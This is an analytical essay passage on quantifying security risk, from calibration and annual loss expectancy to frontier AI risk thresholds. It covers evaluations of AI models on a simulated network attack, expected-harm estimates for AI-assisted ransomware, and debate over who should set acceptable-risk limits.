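Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) blamed organizations for relying on overconfident experts, not improving their models when new data arrive, and never measuring how well their forecasts perform. They wanted experts to be calibrated, which means that events an expert considers 10% likely should happen about 10% of the time. If an analyst gives each of 50 systems a 10% chance of failing this year, about five should fail. If fifteen fail, the estimates were much too low and the analyst should raise them.

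The evidence for this approach comes mainly from research on human judgment. Neugent and colleagues quoted a 1975 paper by Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, who found that people often give too narrow a range of possible outcomes. An interviewer can reduce this bias by first asking for stories in which the result is extremely good or extremely bad. As of 1985, security specialists had paid almost no attention to this research, so Hubbard and Seiersen were reviving advice that was already available. But evidence that training improves estimates doesn't answer Parker, because it doesn't show that organizations with trained estimators suffer smaller losses.

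Calibration is also much harder to check for rare events. Suppose an organization has gone *n* years without a certain kind of disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest yearly probability *p* consistent with this record satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Thirty years without such a disaster therefore rule out only a frequency higher than about once in ten years. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in 300 years would take about 900 years of records without one. Ninety similar organizations could supply those records in ten years if they shared their data and attackers did not change their methods during that time.

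Shared data have become easier to find since Parker wrote. In *Policy Implications of Faulty Cyber Risk Models and How to Fix Them*, Baker (2020) listed several sources, including Verizon's reports on data breaches and Cyentia's ten-year review of losses. This weakens Parker's claim that there are no data, although Cyentia is Baker's company and has a commercial interest in saying that data exist. Such collections also include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

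Cyentia was also preparing a study of the largest losses, which can greatly raise an average. If 99 incidents cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the typical loss. An ALE based on a few years of ordinary incidents, with no such large loss among them, can therefore be far too low.

### Security measurement in 2025 and 2026

NIST (2009) wrote that researchers had spent decades trying to measure computer security "with varying degrees of success". Since then they have made the most progress on narrow questions whose answers are soon known. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes daily estimates of the probability that attackers will exploit each publicly known software flaw in the next 30 days. It released the fourth version of its forecasting system in March 2025. Anyone with records of actual attacks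 can check the forecasts against them a month later, as Hubbard and Seiersen recommend.

In May 2025, researchers at NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed a way to estimate the probability that attackers had already exploited a flaw. They said they needed industry's help to measure how well it performed, because existing lists of exploited flaws might have gaps.

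An organization can use these probabilities to decide which of a thousand known flaws to repair first, but it can't add them up to get its yearly loss, because they don't cover undiscovered flaws, dishonest employees or the cost of a successful attack. Neugent and colleagues concluded in 1985 that there was no widely accepted way to measure a level of computer security, and that is still true in 2026.

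## Numerical thresholds for AI risk

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by the systems' capabilities. Either way, they had to choose where to set the limit, as the Air Force had done with its unexplained 10%.

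### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold might require, for example, that a new system raise the probability of a certain amount of criminal damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help, that triggers extra precautions.

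A developer can test a system's abilities before releasing it, but the harm also depends on who gets access, how many of them attempt an attack and how well their victims are protected. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using both capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out how particular abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level. It would base release decisions mainly on the capability tests, because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable.

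They thought setting a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its next product carried. But they warned that a company under such a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates, as Air Force staff had under the 10% limit.

### What developers have put in numbers

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compared the published thresholds of three leading developers. None put a number on acceptable harm from cyberattacks. Google DeepMind came closest to a risk threshold by referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it did not say how much harm is severe. OpenAI listed abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had written that its exact cyber threshold was "not clear at present", and in February 2026 it dropped the category without specifying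 the threshold.

This difference mattered in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tested both models on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten in the institute's most recent evaluation. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

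Developers have been more willing to state numbers for the speed of AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues showed that the two can be equivalent. If normal progress is *r* a year, doubling it for a year adds an extra *r*. Progress at five times the normal rate for *m* months adds 4*r* × *m*/12, which equals *r* when *m* = 3. They proposed a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. By Anthropic's index of test scores, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. Anyone with the scores can check that calculation, but it does not measure how much harm faster progress would do.

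### One estimate of AI-assisted ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm itself. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. For each one they calculated

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

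This is annual loss expectancy with the frequency divided into three parts. One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups steal data and use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. To establish a baseline, the researchers estimated the harm such groups would do without useful AI:

| Input | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
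|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The 6.4% probability of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as 60% for getting into the network and 50% for running malicious code there. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

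Many of these inputs are guesses based on other guesses. The researchers assumed there were about 200 groups of the right size, then reduced this to ten by estimating what share attacked companies of this size, used both forms of extortion and got in through software flaws. They settled on 200 attempts after calculating 150 from the groups' workload, 350 from reported successes and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated.

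To estimate what AI would change, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. Some of the links between inputs and benchmarks were weak. For example, they tied success in ransom negotiations to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, though they admitted that neither benchmark was ideal for this.

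The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. The ransomware scenario alone required up to 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

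They compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated experts' estimate.

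Finally, the researchers turned the estimates into probability distributions and drew 100,000 random combinations. For the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely harm of about $103 million a year. The 5th to 95th percentile range was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The $1 million difference between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure the harm AI adds, because the baseline is best guesses multiplied together and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.

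Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures partly so that experts could see precisely where they disagreed. Slayton found risk analysis valuable for a similar reason.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks but not for biology

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. For cyberattacks, they began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each if the public could use it. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 5,000 additional attempts a year, a 60% success rate and a $4 million loss per successful attack, which comes to $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds was $67.9 billion.

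They compared this with the damage threshold in a California law, which defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To get below that threshold, a developer would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They estimated that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion, but they had no measurements of how well such vetting works.

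The 60% success rate came from Mythos Preview succeeding in six of ten attempts on the simulated network. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, taken from the ransomware scenario, gave 8.4% instead. Using that figure would lower the estimate of added harm from ransomware and data theft at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The discrepancy was left unresolved.

Their expected-harm calculation gave a reason to care about the proposed threshold but did not determine where to put it. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step attack even once within a fixed computing budget and number of trials. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had managed it, and wrote that the threshold would stay the same even if the harm figures changed. This limited use of the harm calculation fits the advice of Koessler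 and colleagues, who wanted risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without being the only basis for it.

For biological weapons, they could not set a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no record exists for estimating how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people die. Experts would have to judge the chances of attackers who have never tried, and nobody could check those estimates against actual attacks.

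The available tests also concentrate on knowledge, but much of the difficulty is in the physical work. Suppose AI raises the chance of successful planning from 10% to 100%, but the remaining work still succeeds only once in a thousand tries. The overall chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and better planning cannot raise it further. Anthropic did test how much its models helped people with laboratory protocols. Participants scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. But the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

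The attempt did identify the missing information as estimates of how much AI helps attackers with the stages that currently stop them. Anterola and colleagues considered this a substantive result. Whether anyone learns from it in Slayton's sense depends on whether developers and regulators now obtain those estimates.

### Old problems in the new estimates

Anterola and colleagues do not cite Slayton's article, so applying its argument to AI is an inference. But the methods are similar enough to make the comparison useful, and the cyber models cover some of the same crimes.

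Loss data are still scarce. Murray and colleagues found that attackers reveal little except their successes, while victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, as Parker had complained. Security companies' estimates of the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 also varied widely, from about $550,000 to $2.73 million.

Attackers also keep adapting. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal files but now increasingly just steals them, which puts it outside the scenario described above. AI systems change even faster. In their 2025 estimates, Murray and colleagues treated a Cybench score of 55% as the state of the art. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

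Results on the UK institute's simulated network changed just as quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts at the 32-step attack. In April the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, and in a later evaluation the model succeeded in six. Anterola and colleagues estimated the added harm from ransomware and data theft at large companies to be $18 billion a year. With the April result, their estimate would have been $9 billion. Chance may explain part of the difference between the two evaluations, because ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate.

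An average can still obscure rare disasters, as annual loss expectancy did. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms. A $100 billion disaster with a yearly probability of one in a thousand would add only $0.1 billion to the total. Anterola and colleagues acknowledged that they were comparing a yearly total with a legal limit meant for single incidents. Murray and colleagues suggested that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability of harm exceeding a given amount.

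Automated estimation has returned as well, with language models replacing the packages' standard frequencies. The simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Their written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the reduction to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline and so lowered the average by leaving out the worst outcomes. They found this by examining the individual answers, and a company that looked only at the total could have missed it.

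### What is different about AI

Under the 1979 guideline, an agency mostly weighed its own losses against its own costs, and it usually bore the loss if it underestimated a risk. AI thresholds are meant to limit harm to other people, and Koessler and colleagues deliberately left out risks to the company itself. Suppose a release earns a developer $2 billion and costs the victims of cybercrime $3 billion. The developer would profit from the release, so weighing only its own costs and benefits, as agencies mostly did, would not protect the victims.

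Slayton's argument is less reassuring for AI. An agency that learned about its own weaknesses benefited directly, but what an AI developer learns helps a company attacked with ransomware only if the developer changes its product or restricts access to it. Outsiders therefore have a stronger reason to want figures they can check.

The newer models can also include uncertainty, which the old worksheets had no place for. The single estimate of $103 million is well below a limit of $1 billion, but the 95th percentile is $1.75 billion, so the harm might exceed the limit. A regulator could require 95% confidence that harm will stay under the limit, and this scenario would fail. Such a rule works only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty, and the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones. Anterola and colleagues did not use the uncertainty in their inputs to calculate a range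 for the total.

Developers have another advantage over the agencies of the 1970s, which could not test the abilities of the people who might rob them. A developer can test its model repeatedly before release, then decide whether to offer it to everyone, only to vetted customers, or to nobody outside the company. These tests provide evidence for one part of the calculation, but not for how many people will misuse the model.

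### Nuclear and aviation limits, and who should set them

Regulators outside the American nuclear industry also use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues.

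These limits are useful even though nobody can verify them by waiting. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. The risk of AI misuse can't be calculated from parts in the same way, because it depends on what people choose to do. Murray and colleagues pointed out that nuclear power and aviation also took decades to refine their methods. For now, estimates of AI risk are too uncertain for limits of this kind to settle many cases. The two British limits differ by a factor of 100, and the high end of the ransomware estimate is about 200 times the low end, so an equally uncertain estimate could extend from "broadly acceptable" to unacceptable.

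In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) drew on the nuclear precedent to warn that AI companies and safety organizations had taken over the decision about which risks to accept. They described the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and leave society's representatives to decide whether to accept it. They argued that the companies and organizations were using a supposed arms race with China and speculative dangers to justify weaker limits, especially for military AI.

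They object to weak limits set by interested parties, not to numbers. Koessler and colleagues also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but encouraged companies to start experimenting with their own. Khlaaf and Myers West would hold AI in military and other safety-critical systems to the limits that already apply there. A developer that could not show that its system met those limits could not deploy it.

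The proposed threshold for AI research shows why their warning matters. Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum that all three developers had already implicitly accepted, so they chose the least demanding wording. Companies could still adopt stricter limits, but a common threshold derived this way cannot require more than the most permissive company has already accepted.
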